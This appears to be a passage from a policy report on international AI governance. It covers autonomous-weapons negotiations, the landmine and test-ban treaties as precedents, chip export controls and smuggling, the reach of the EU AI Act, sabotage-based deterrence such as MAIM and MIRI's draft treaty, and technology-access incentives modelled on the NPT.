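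The ICRC's legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, replies that better technology can't remove the ethical objection to letting an algorithm decide who dies. Hinds and the opponents of a treaty agree that commanders remain responsible for what their weapons do, but disagree about whether this is enough when a commander can't predict which target a machine will choose. Existing law doesn't settle how much a commander must be able to predict, and specifying this would be one of the more useful things a new instrument could do.

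### Voluntary promises at A Coruña

Governments have also tried non-binding agreements. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and 35 of them endorsed 20 principles. These countries affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which leaves each government to decide what to share.

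Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had supported a more modest blueprint. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the new text.

The summit may have lost 25 supporters because its promises were more specific. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The two explanations are hard to separate because the American position changed at the same time as the text.

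### The Trump-Xi understanding

On 20 November, the day before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. This agreement is separate from the alert channel that the two governments had agreed to set up in September.

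The understanding has a narrower precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears to cover far more decisions, but it is unwritten and has no means of verification, and the public knows it mainly from one side's description.

"Involved" can mean very different things. An officer who approves each target is involved, and so is one who sends out a swarm of drones with orders to attack any vehicle in an area for the next six hours. Without an agreed text, the two armies could adopt opposite practices and both claim to be keeping the promise. Neither could check the other's practice from outside, for the same reason that inspectors would struggle to.

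The promise might still be useful if it gives officers on both sides a reason to keep people in their procedures, or gives diplomats something to refer to in a crisis. Like the alert channel, the promise required the United States to give up almost nothing, so the government could accept it in the same week that it resisted binding rules in Geneva.

### Landmines: a ban without the major powers

States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could now write a treaty outside the CCW, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this for landmines after the CCW's parties tightened their rules in May 1996 but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty banning them, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and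 Israel have never joined.

The ban still had a large effect. More than 50 countries had once produced anti-personnel mines, and by the mid-2020s all but about a dozen had given up production. Countries that joined the ban destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade nearly disappeared.

The treaty's effect on countries that haven't joined is harder to measure. The United States barely used anti-personnel mines after 1991, but its moratorium on exports began in 1992, before the treaty existed. In November 2024 it agreed to supply these mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since its invasion in 2022, and the treaty has had no visible effect on this.

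Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the mine ban treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and Al-Monitor (2026) attributes the European withdrawals to Russian threats. The treaty requires only six months' notice from a country that is not at war. These countries had given up mines for more than a decade while Russia kept them, but they left the treaty once they thought they might have to fight Russia.

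A ban on autonomous weapons would put the same countries in a worse position, because losing autonomous drones would probably hurt them more than losing mines. Public disapproval might also be weaker. Mines keep injuring farmers and children for decades after a war, and the cause is obvious. After a drone strike, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a computer chose the target.

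### The test ban: a treaty that has never taken effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 took the opposite approach by making its entry into force depend on the countries that mattered most. Its negotiators also worked by consensus, in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where India blocked the final text. Australia got around India's veto by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. But under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it.

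Thirty years after it opened for signature, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. By 2025, 178 states had ratified it, but it cannot take effect without nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify.

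Such a rule is hard to satisfy even when each country is likely to ratify. If each of 44 countries had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10 per cent (0.95⁴⁴). With five named countries, it would be 77 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because real decisions are linked, as Russia's revocation shows. If an AI treaty had to require ratification by named states, it would do better to name very few.

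The test ban has nevertheless achieved much of its purpose. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1998, but only North Korea tested from then until 2025. States that signed the treaty set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations record underground shocks and sounds in the oceans and atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six North Korean tests.

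But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspicious site, because that power begins only when the treaty takes effect. In 2019 American intelligence officials alleged that Russia was probably conducting very small tests, which are the hardest to detect from a distance. An inspection might have resolved the dispute.

Governments could copy part of this for AI by paying for a monitoring body before the leading states accept any limits. But a nuclear explosion sends a signal through the ground to neighbouring countries, while a training run or a drone's targeting software may produce nothing that outsiders can detect. An AI monitoring body would therefore need access from the start, which the test-ban treaty still lacks.

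### A weak text with the major powers or a strong treaty without them

Supporters of a consensus text can point out that it includes the countries that build the weapons. The 98 states that favoured or were open to binding rules would make up about three-quarters of the CCW if all were parties, but the states that resisted include several of the world's leading makers of military drones. A treaty without them might therefore have low coverage despite its many members. Shared definitions can also make it easier to agree on stricter rules later. Some negotiators in Geneva told NPR that the result was better than nothing and proved that the UN's disarmament process could still work.

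Consensus has occasionally produced a strong rule. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol, but none of them saw much need for blinding lasers. The Pentagon evidently expects autonomous weapons to matter much more, since it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

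The Guardian reported that the convention has also produced no new weapons law in 30 years. Its parties added a protocol in 2003, but it covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war and doesn't restrict any weapon. Waiting for consensus until 2028 gives the technology two more years to spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warns that criminals and other non-state groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons.

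A separate treaty could be ready sooner, as the landmine ban was, and opponents could not weaken its wording. Its members could refuse to make, buy or export the weapons, which would put some pressure on manufacturers elsewhere. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* cites the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as cases where states were unwilling to regulate only some types of a weapon. But none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, so even a comprehensive rule can fail to cover any existing weapons.

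The better choice depends partly on which danger is the main worry. If it is that autonomous weapons will spread to dozens of armies and then to criminals, a treaty among most of the world's states would help even without the great powers. If the main worry is that American, Russian or Chinese systems will react mistakenly to each other and start a war, only an agreement that includes those countries can address it, and even a modest one would reduce the risk more than a ban they ignore.

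States can also have both a ban and weaker rules that bind countries outside it. The landmine rules that the CCW's parties agreed in 1996 still bind the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel. They forbid mines that ordinary detectors can't find and require armies to fence and mark many minefields. They also still limit how Finland, Poland and the Baltic states can lay mines now that those countries have left the landmine ban. The work due in 2028 could produce a similar minimum for autonomous weapons, but only if Russia and the United States don't block it.

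## Acting on countries that have not agreed: chips, market rules and force

A government that refuses every AI treaty may still need foreign chips and customers, and its data centres are vulnerable to attack. Other states can therefore limit its AI programme without its consent by refusing to sell it chips, setting conditions for companies that want to sell in their markets, or threatening to disable a dangerous project. These methods avoid the need for consensus that held up the Geneva talks. But some still rely on the states most likely to refuse an agreement, and a country that has been cut off or attacked once has good reason to make itself harder to pressure.

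### Who controls the supply of chips

Only a few companies can carry out each step in supplying advanced AI chips.

| Step | Who controls it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American companies, mostly Nvidia | Huawei and Cambricon design chips in China |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | China makes less advanced chips with older machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Chinese factories produce far fewer chips |
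| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Huawei ships its own, without naming the source |
| Cloud | Mostly American companies | Data centres in third countries rent out chips |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines print the smallest ones. High-bandwidth memory is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Opponents need to block only one step of chip production, so a country that wanted full independence would have to replace them all.

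Nvidia faces growing competition in chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. This hardly weakens Washington's control, since Google and Broadcom are also American. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that nearly half of the AI compute sold from 2022 to 2025 is available to rent through the cloud.

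The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, but it still needs allies to restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines and parts. Tang reports that some Senate bills would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that these allies do not fully match them now.

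MIRI argues that if China joined the United States and its close allies, no other country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders' existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete. But algorithms are improving much faster than chips wear out, so supply controls work best before a country has bought a large stock of chips.

The chip supply chain is a poor tool for restraining the United States, which controls much of it. It could be very effective against a Gulf state with no chip industry, if the United States wanted to use it and China did not offer a substitute. China is the hard case, and the United States has been trying to restrict its supply of chips since October 2022.

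### What the controls on China have achieved

The controls have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China. Memory is a particular problem. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, even though the country's memory industry is booming.

*Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT accelerator card, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. Memory has become more expensive worldwide, so the controls explain only part of these increases.

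Chinese developers have nevertheless built models, such as Kimi K3, that come close to the American frontier. These controls seem to have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its best models. The controls might have achieved more if American policy had been steadier.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners would have had nearly unrestricted access to American chips, most other countries would have faced caps on their purchases, and about 25 adversaries would have been unable to buy the chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it lifted that restriction in July.

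In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Few reached the mainland, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a senior American official told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been minimal. In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

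By November Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, and that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. These figures are hard to reconcile because they imply a price of only $4,000 a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the H200s as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

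If the number is right, Beijing was keeping out almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. A supplier has little leverage over a country that refuses its chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The earlier estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the total in two ways. Indictments and news reports about chips that went missing outside China suggest about 530,000, after allowing for false allegations and undetected cases. Reports about sellers inside China suggest about 700,000.

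The two figures roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both rely on guesses about how many diverted chips have gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of them. The documented allegations total only about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total.

One of the two cases, involving the Singapore-based company Megaspeed, is disputed. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the two companies are right, the documented total falls by about two-fifths.

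Trade statistics provide separate evidence of chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, although the figures do not show what was inside the servers.

Even the low estimates are large compared with the legal trade in H200s. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. Grunewald also estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

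Enforcement depends on governments that may have other priorities. Singapore and Malaysia are investigating whether chips left their territory for forbidden destinations, and Malaysia says it will not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. According to Tang, the US Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

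The American rule of November 2026 is meant to close the remote route. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and that it brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing significant compute to Chinese companies.

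"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance. An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. That is less than a tenth of the 10,000 chips Barnett thinks might be enough to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing chips among several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

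The rule is strict as written, but it depends on sellers knowing who the final customer is. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies have Chinese owners. If American officials can overlook the ownership of buyers in California, they will find it harder to trace customers through several companies in Southeast Asia.

### Whether chip controls encourage independence

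China is shifting its chip purchases towards its own suppliers. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies are set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls began in 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that were worse than Nvidia's. Those sales give the manufacturers money and experience.

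Controls can have a similar effect on friendly countries. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) argues that the Diffusion Rule made the United States a less reliable supplier and encouraged other countries to seek domestic control over data, chips, energy and skilled staff. But most of these countries cannot replace ASML or TSMC, so they are more likely to build data centres at home and fill them with imported chips, which leaves them dependent on the same suppliers.

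A coalition would have more leverage over countries outside a future AI agreement if it acted soon than if it waited for Chinese chip factories to grow. Huawei currently makes too few chips to supply many of those countries, but China could eventually sell to them if it stayed out of the agreement. If China joined, its chip industry would need to be under the same controls as those of other members.

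### How European law reaches foreign companies

A government can also regulate foreign developers that sell in its market. Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers an AI system run abroad if people in the EU use its output. A European bank therefore could not avoid the rules by paying a foreign firm to screen its loan applicants with AI and send back the results.

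A foreign company that offers a general-purpose model must usually appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54). The main exception is for open-weight models that pose no systemic risk. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary (Articles 91 and 92).

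If a model breaks the rules, the Commission can ask the company to fix it, to restrict its availability or to withdraw it from the market (Article 93). If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The EU can use these powers without the approval of the American or Chinese government. They work because most large developers want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide influence of European rules the "Brussels effect". This effect is strongest when a company finds it cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate version for Europe.

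AI only partly fits this description. A developer will rarely train a second frontier model just for Europe, so a safety test that the Commission requires may benefit users elsewhere. But the developer can easily withhold the model from some countries. In 2024 Meta kept new versions of its Llama models out of the EU because it considered the regulations unpredictable.

The EU AI Act largely doesn't cover a model that nobody sells or uses in the EU. For example, a defence ministry could train one in secret, or a company could use its best model only to design the next one. The Act also exempts research done before a model reaches the market. Fines have little effect on a developer with no customers, offices or assets in the EU.

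Market rules therefore give Europe some influence over commercial products but hardly any over a country's decision to build superintelligence. Europe could lose its influence over products if the developer's own government limited exports, as the US government moved to do with Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

The Act is less likely than chip controls to make a country build its own supply, because a foreign developer can comply or leave Europe without replacing any equipment. The Act may have a larger effect on Europe itself. If American companies withdrew their best models, Europe would have to rely more on Mistral AI or on Chinese open-weight models. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

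### Watching a country from outside

Before other countries threaten a non-party, they need to know what it is doing. They can monitor it without its permission by using national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted communications. These can show a large data centre under construction and the power stations that will supply it, but they are much worse at showing what the chips inside are computing.

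MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on its members' intelligence agencies to detect dangerous AI activities in countries that have not joined. It encourages members to help with this but does not require them to. A central office would receive their reports, and the treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A non-party could refuse any inspection and would not be bound by the members' promise not to hide sites from one another's satellites.

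Because large data centres have many legitimate uses, even good intelligence could mislead. Suppose there are 100 of them in countries outside the agreement, and one is carrying out a forbidden training run. Intelligence agencies have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average they will suspect about six centres, five of them innocent. These numbers are invented, but they show why suspicion would justify a closer look but not an air strike. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because its intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

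Any attack would also have to come before the developer finishes training the model and copies it elsewhere, because destroying the data centre after that would not remove the model.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers can restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction."

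The argument starts with a government whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either way, the government would have a strong reason to stop the project. It probably could, because a frontier project relies on large data centres that are hard to protect from hackers, disloyal employees or missiles. Each power should therefore expect others to disable any attempt to gain a decisive lead, and decide not to try.

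Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses:

1. Spying on the developer.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres away from cities, keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They think burying a data centre to protect it from attack would be impractical, because construction would take three to five times as long and might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

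MAIM is attractive when some countries refuse to join a treaty, because the United States and China, whose refusal would do the most damage, can practise it without signing anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a similar situation may arise by default, and that states might either restrain themselves because of the threat of sabotage or escalate by carrying it out.

However, the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A country that starts a nuclear war may be destroyed, while one whose AI project fails mainly loses the project. Suppose a government values a successful project at 100 and would spend 10 on it. It can expect to gain from trying unless its rivals have at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If failure also brought a punishment of 1,000, a chance of about 8 per cent would be enough to deter it. Sabotage alone must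 therefore be very reliable to deter a project, and rivals that expect to have to detect the project before disabling it may not be confident of doing both.

Secrecy also makes sabotage less useful as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail unpredictably, which would make sabotage hard to recognise. That lowers the risk of retaliation, but a government that blames its own engineers for a failure learns nothing about its rival's resolve. An open attack would show that resolve more clearly, but with a higher risk of war.

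The strategy also depends on a rival noticing an advance and finding it intolerable. It might stop a sudden bid for dominance but allow a slow race in which neither side moves far enough ahead to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary. They expect the fear of sabotage to make inspections more attractive, since a state that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to have them attacked. Deterrence would then rely on some of the cooperation it was supposed to replace.

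### MIRI's protective actions

MIRI's draft treaty would put similar threats under common rules. Article XII covers any country or organisation that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If these fail, or there is no time for them, a member may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

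Several conditions are meant to prevent abuse. An action must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians and end once the threat has gone. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not seek territory or a change of government. Other members promise not to retaliate. MIRI believes that stating these terms openly makes the threat clearer and harder to misuse than leaving it unspoken.

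Most of the safeguards apply after an attack. Any member can act on what it considers credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the action later. The United States and China can each block the council's decisions, so neither could be punished for an unjustified strike. A smaller country considering membership would have to trust both powers to handle intelligence and missiles responsibly.

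The plan could work against an isolated country with a few data centres if the United States and China agreed. They could cut off chips and trade, and the target would have few ways to respond. If either supported the target, some chips and goods would still get through, and an attack might set the United States and China against each other. Even the steps that seem most forceful therefore need both countries to cooperate, as the treaty itself does.

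### Nuclear-armed targets

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including the United States, China, Russia, India and North Korea. An air strike on any of them could start a nuclear war, however carefully the attacker described its aims. Treaty members' promise not to retaliate would not bind a target that had never joined. Even if the United States and China had both signed, it is hard to imagine Washington accepting a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas as protective.

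Cyberattacks are a more believable threat against a nuclear-armed country, but they usually delay a project without ending it. The target can repair the damage, disconnect its systems and try again. It may also retaliate with cyberattacks on power stations or banks, which would affect many more people than the original sabotage.

Whether such risks are acceptable depends on how likely disaster seems without action. MIRI thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, so it would allow force as a last resort. A government that puts the danger at 1 per cent would be reluctant to risk a nuclear exchange over it. A nuclear-armed target would know this and might doubt the threat, so a coalition would have to persuade it that they really shared MIRI's view.

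### What the UN Charter allows

The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state (Article 2(4)). The two main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51). MIRI's draft relies on self-defence, claiming that the speed and scale of the threat may require members to act before an attack happens.

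Few lawyers would readily accept that claim, though many think a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to begin. The classic test comes from an American letter of 1841 about the steamship *Caroline*, which British forces had destroyed to stop it supplying Canadian rebels. Under this test, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in several months is not an armed attack, and its owner may not intend to harm anyone. MIRI could reply that waiting for harm would make self-defence impossible, but that is more a reason to change the law than an account of what it currently allows.

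A new treaty could not simply create another exception, because it would not bind a country that refused to sign and because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other agreements. The legal position of each step is roughly as follows.

| Step against a non-party | Position in international law |
|---|---|
| Satellite observation | Lawful |
| Refusing to sell chips, or imposing sanctions | Usually lawful, subject to trade agreements |
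| Espionage | No general treaty forbids it, though the target's own laws do |
| Covert or open cyberattack | Probably violates sovereignty; may count as force if it causes physical damage |
| Seizing chips or bombing a data centre on the target's territory | Unlawful without Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence |

The threat alone may be illegal too. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is threatening it. That is a problem for MAIM, which needs governments to publicize their readiness to attack. Threatening only cyberattacks that cause no physical damage would strengthen their legal position but weaken the deterrent.

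Great powers can ignore these rules more easily than small countries because they can veto any Security Council response. But the law still affects how other countries react. A coalition would need other governments to share intelligence, open their airspace and enforce sanctions, and they may refuse if they consider an attack illegal.

### How earlier targets responded

Attacks on nuclear programmes show that force can delay a project but also make it harder to monitor. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq then began a secret, more determined effort to build a bomb. After American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing inspectors, UN inspections did not resume for four years.

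The cyberweapon Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2010. Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks did serious damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which is partly why the agency could not verify Iran's uranium stock a year later.

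After an attack, an AI programme might recover faster if its owner had spare chips and copies of its software, or much more slowly if the owner could not replace the chips. Force and export controls would therefore work better together than separately. But a government that expected an attack could divide its chips among smaller hidden sites. These would be much harder for outsiders to find, though each would be less useful for training, at least until better methods made it easier to train across distant sites.

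## Persuading countries to join: access to technology and trade penalties

Chip controls and attacks restrain a country against its will, while a country that gains from an agreement has its own reason to stay in it. If a government considers only its own interests, it will join when

access gained + penalties avoided + extra safety > sovereignty cost.

Extra safety here means only what the country's own membership adds, because the country benefits from others' restraint whether it joins or not. For most countries this is very little. Suppose a state with few chips values the sovereignty it would lose under a training cap at 10 and the extra safety at 1. Members would have to offer rewards and threaten penalties that together are worth more than 9 to that state. A reward counts towards this total only if non-members can't get it.

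### The nuclear bargain

The best-known attempt to reward countries for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other state that joins gives up nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament, and Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. All parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those that can must help develop peaceful uses, paying particular attention to poorer countries.

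In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026) points out that states already had this right as part of their sovereignty. The treaty protects it only for programmes that comply with the weapons ban and accept inspections. Pandey (2026) considers the division into nuclear haves and have-nots flawed, but still calls the exchange a "grand bargain".

Access to technology also mattered when governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear weapons in 2017. Some Western states and campaigners wanted to ban every use of nuclear technology. Futter and Samuel (2023), in *Accommodating Nutopia*, argue that the ban treaty would have been impossible without protections for peaceful nuclear energy.

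### Whether the suppliers kept their side

Article IV does not entitle a country to any particular technology. According to Goodman, several governments proposed amendments that would have guaranteed access to fuel-making technology and obliged suppliers to provide fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States also made clear that the promise of exchange would not override its export controls.

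Those controls soon became stricter. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, and seven supplier countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines go beyond what the NPT requires, especially for equipment that can make either reactor fuel or material for bombs. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that many developing countries regard the group as a "cartel" that denies them technology. China belongs to the group but has sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions that raise the same complaint. These resolutions passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support.

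India has never joined the NPT, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the usual requirement to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, complains that suppliers give India special treatment. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get peaceful technology had even more reason to complain, because India could now get that technology and keep its weapons.

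Suppliers think they have done more than their critics admit. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, sees little evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. That increase is about 50 per cent more than inflation, population growth and new members can explain. The number of countries with nuclear power also rose from six to more than 30. However, $156 million divided among 150 countries is only about $1 million each.

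Resentment can weaken a treaty even if the critics are partly wrong. Herrera, Kulkarni and Garrido (2023) warn that countries may cooperate less in carrying out the NPT's rules if they see no benefit in return. According to Maletta and colleagues, Brazil has called the Additional Protocol an unnecessary burden when the nuclear powers have done so little to disarm.

Governments can distrust even a generous offer. In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that renounced making their own. Goodman recalls that some governments suspected the proposal was an attempt to take away their rights. They could suspect the same of an offer of free access to American AI models for countries that promise not to train their own.

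### Access to AI as a reward

Stauffacher thinks access to AI will determine whether a binding agreement on extreme AI risks is possible. He argues that most countries will refuse if the states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He treats Article IV as both a model and a warning, and wants access to be "real, funded, and early".

Stauffacher suggests three ways to provide access to AI. Richer countries could help others adapt open models to their own languages, laws, farms and hospitals, which brings most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. Neighbouring countries could share a computing centre, as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. Development banks could pay for fully open models like Switzerland's Apertus. Stauffacher adds that donated chips are useless without electricity, internet connections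 and engineers, and that about a third of people are still offline.

Other proposals tie the reward more closely to membership. MIRI would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work and have the United States, China and other large economies pay for much of the early monitoring. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international laboratory share its advances with all members after checking that the advances are safe, since an extra user costs almost nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that countries that seriously or repeatedly break the rules could lose access to shared compute.

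Members can withhold some of these rewards more easily than others. Anyone can download an open model, so releasing one gives a country no reason to join or to obey the rules afterwards, though it may make an agreement seem fairer. Members can keep outsiders from using a shared computing centre and expel countries that break the rules, so access to the centre is a much better incentive.

A shared pool of AI compute would also cost far more than the nuclear equivalent. A pool with 1 per cent of the world's AI compute would have about 171,000 H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, the chips alone would cost roughly $5.3 billion, or 34 times what the IAEA spent on assistance in 2024. If 100 countries shared the pool equally, each could use about 1,700 chips, which is plenty for adapting models but well short of the 10,000 or more that Barnett thinks a frontier training run may need.

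Stauffacher is probably right that most states would reject an agreement that didn't give them access to technology, but most states train no frontier AI. In the earlier example, an agreement among just the three countries with 90 per cent of the world's compute could cover most frontier training. Access matters more for other purposes, such as winning votes at the UN and discouraging countries from hosting data centres for developers who want to escape the rules. It also matters more the longer an agreement lasts, because better algorithms will enable more countries to carry out dangerous training.

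### The danger of sharing too much

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI shared for peaceful purposes could be misused in a similar way. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that even joint research on AI safety could spread technology with dangerous uses, and recommends careful limits on membership and strong information security. But limits on membership would exclude some of the countries that access to the technology is supposed to attract.

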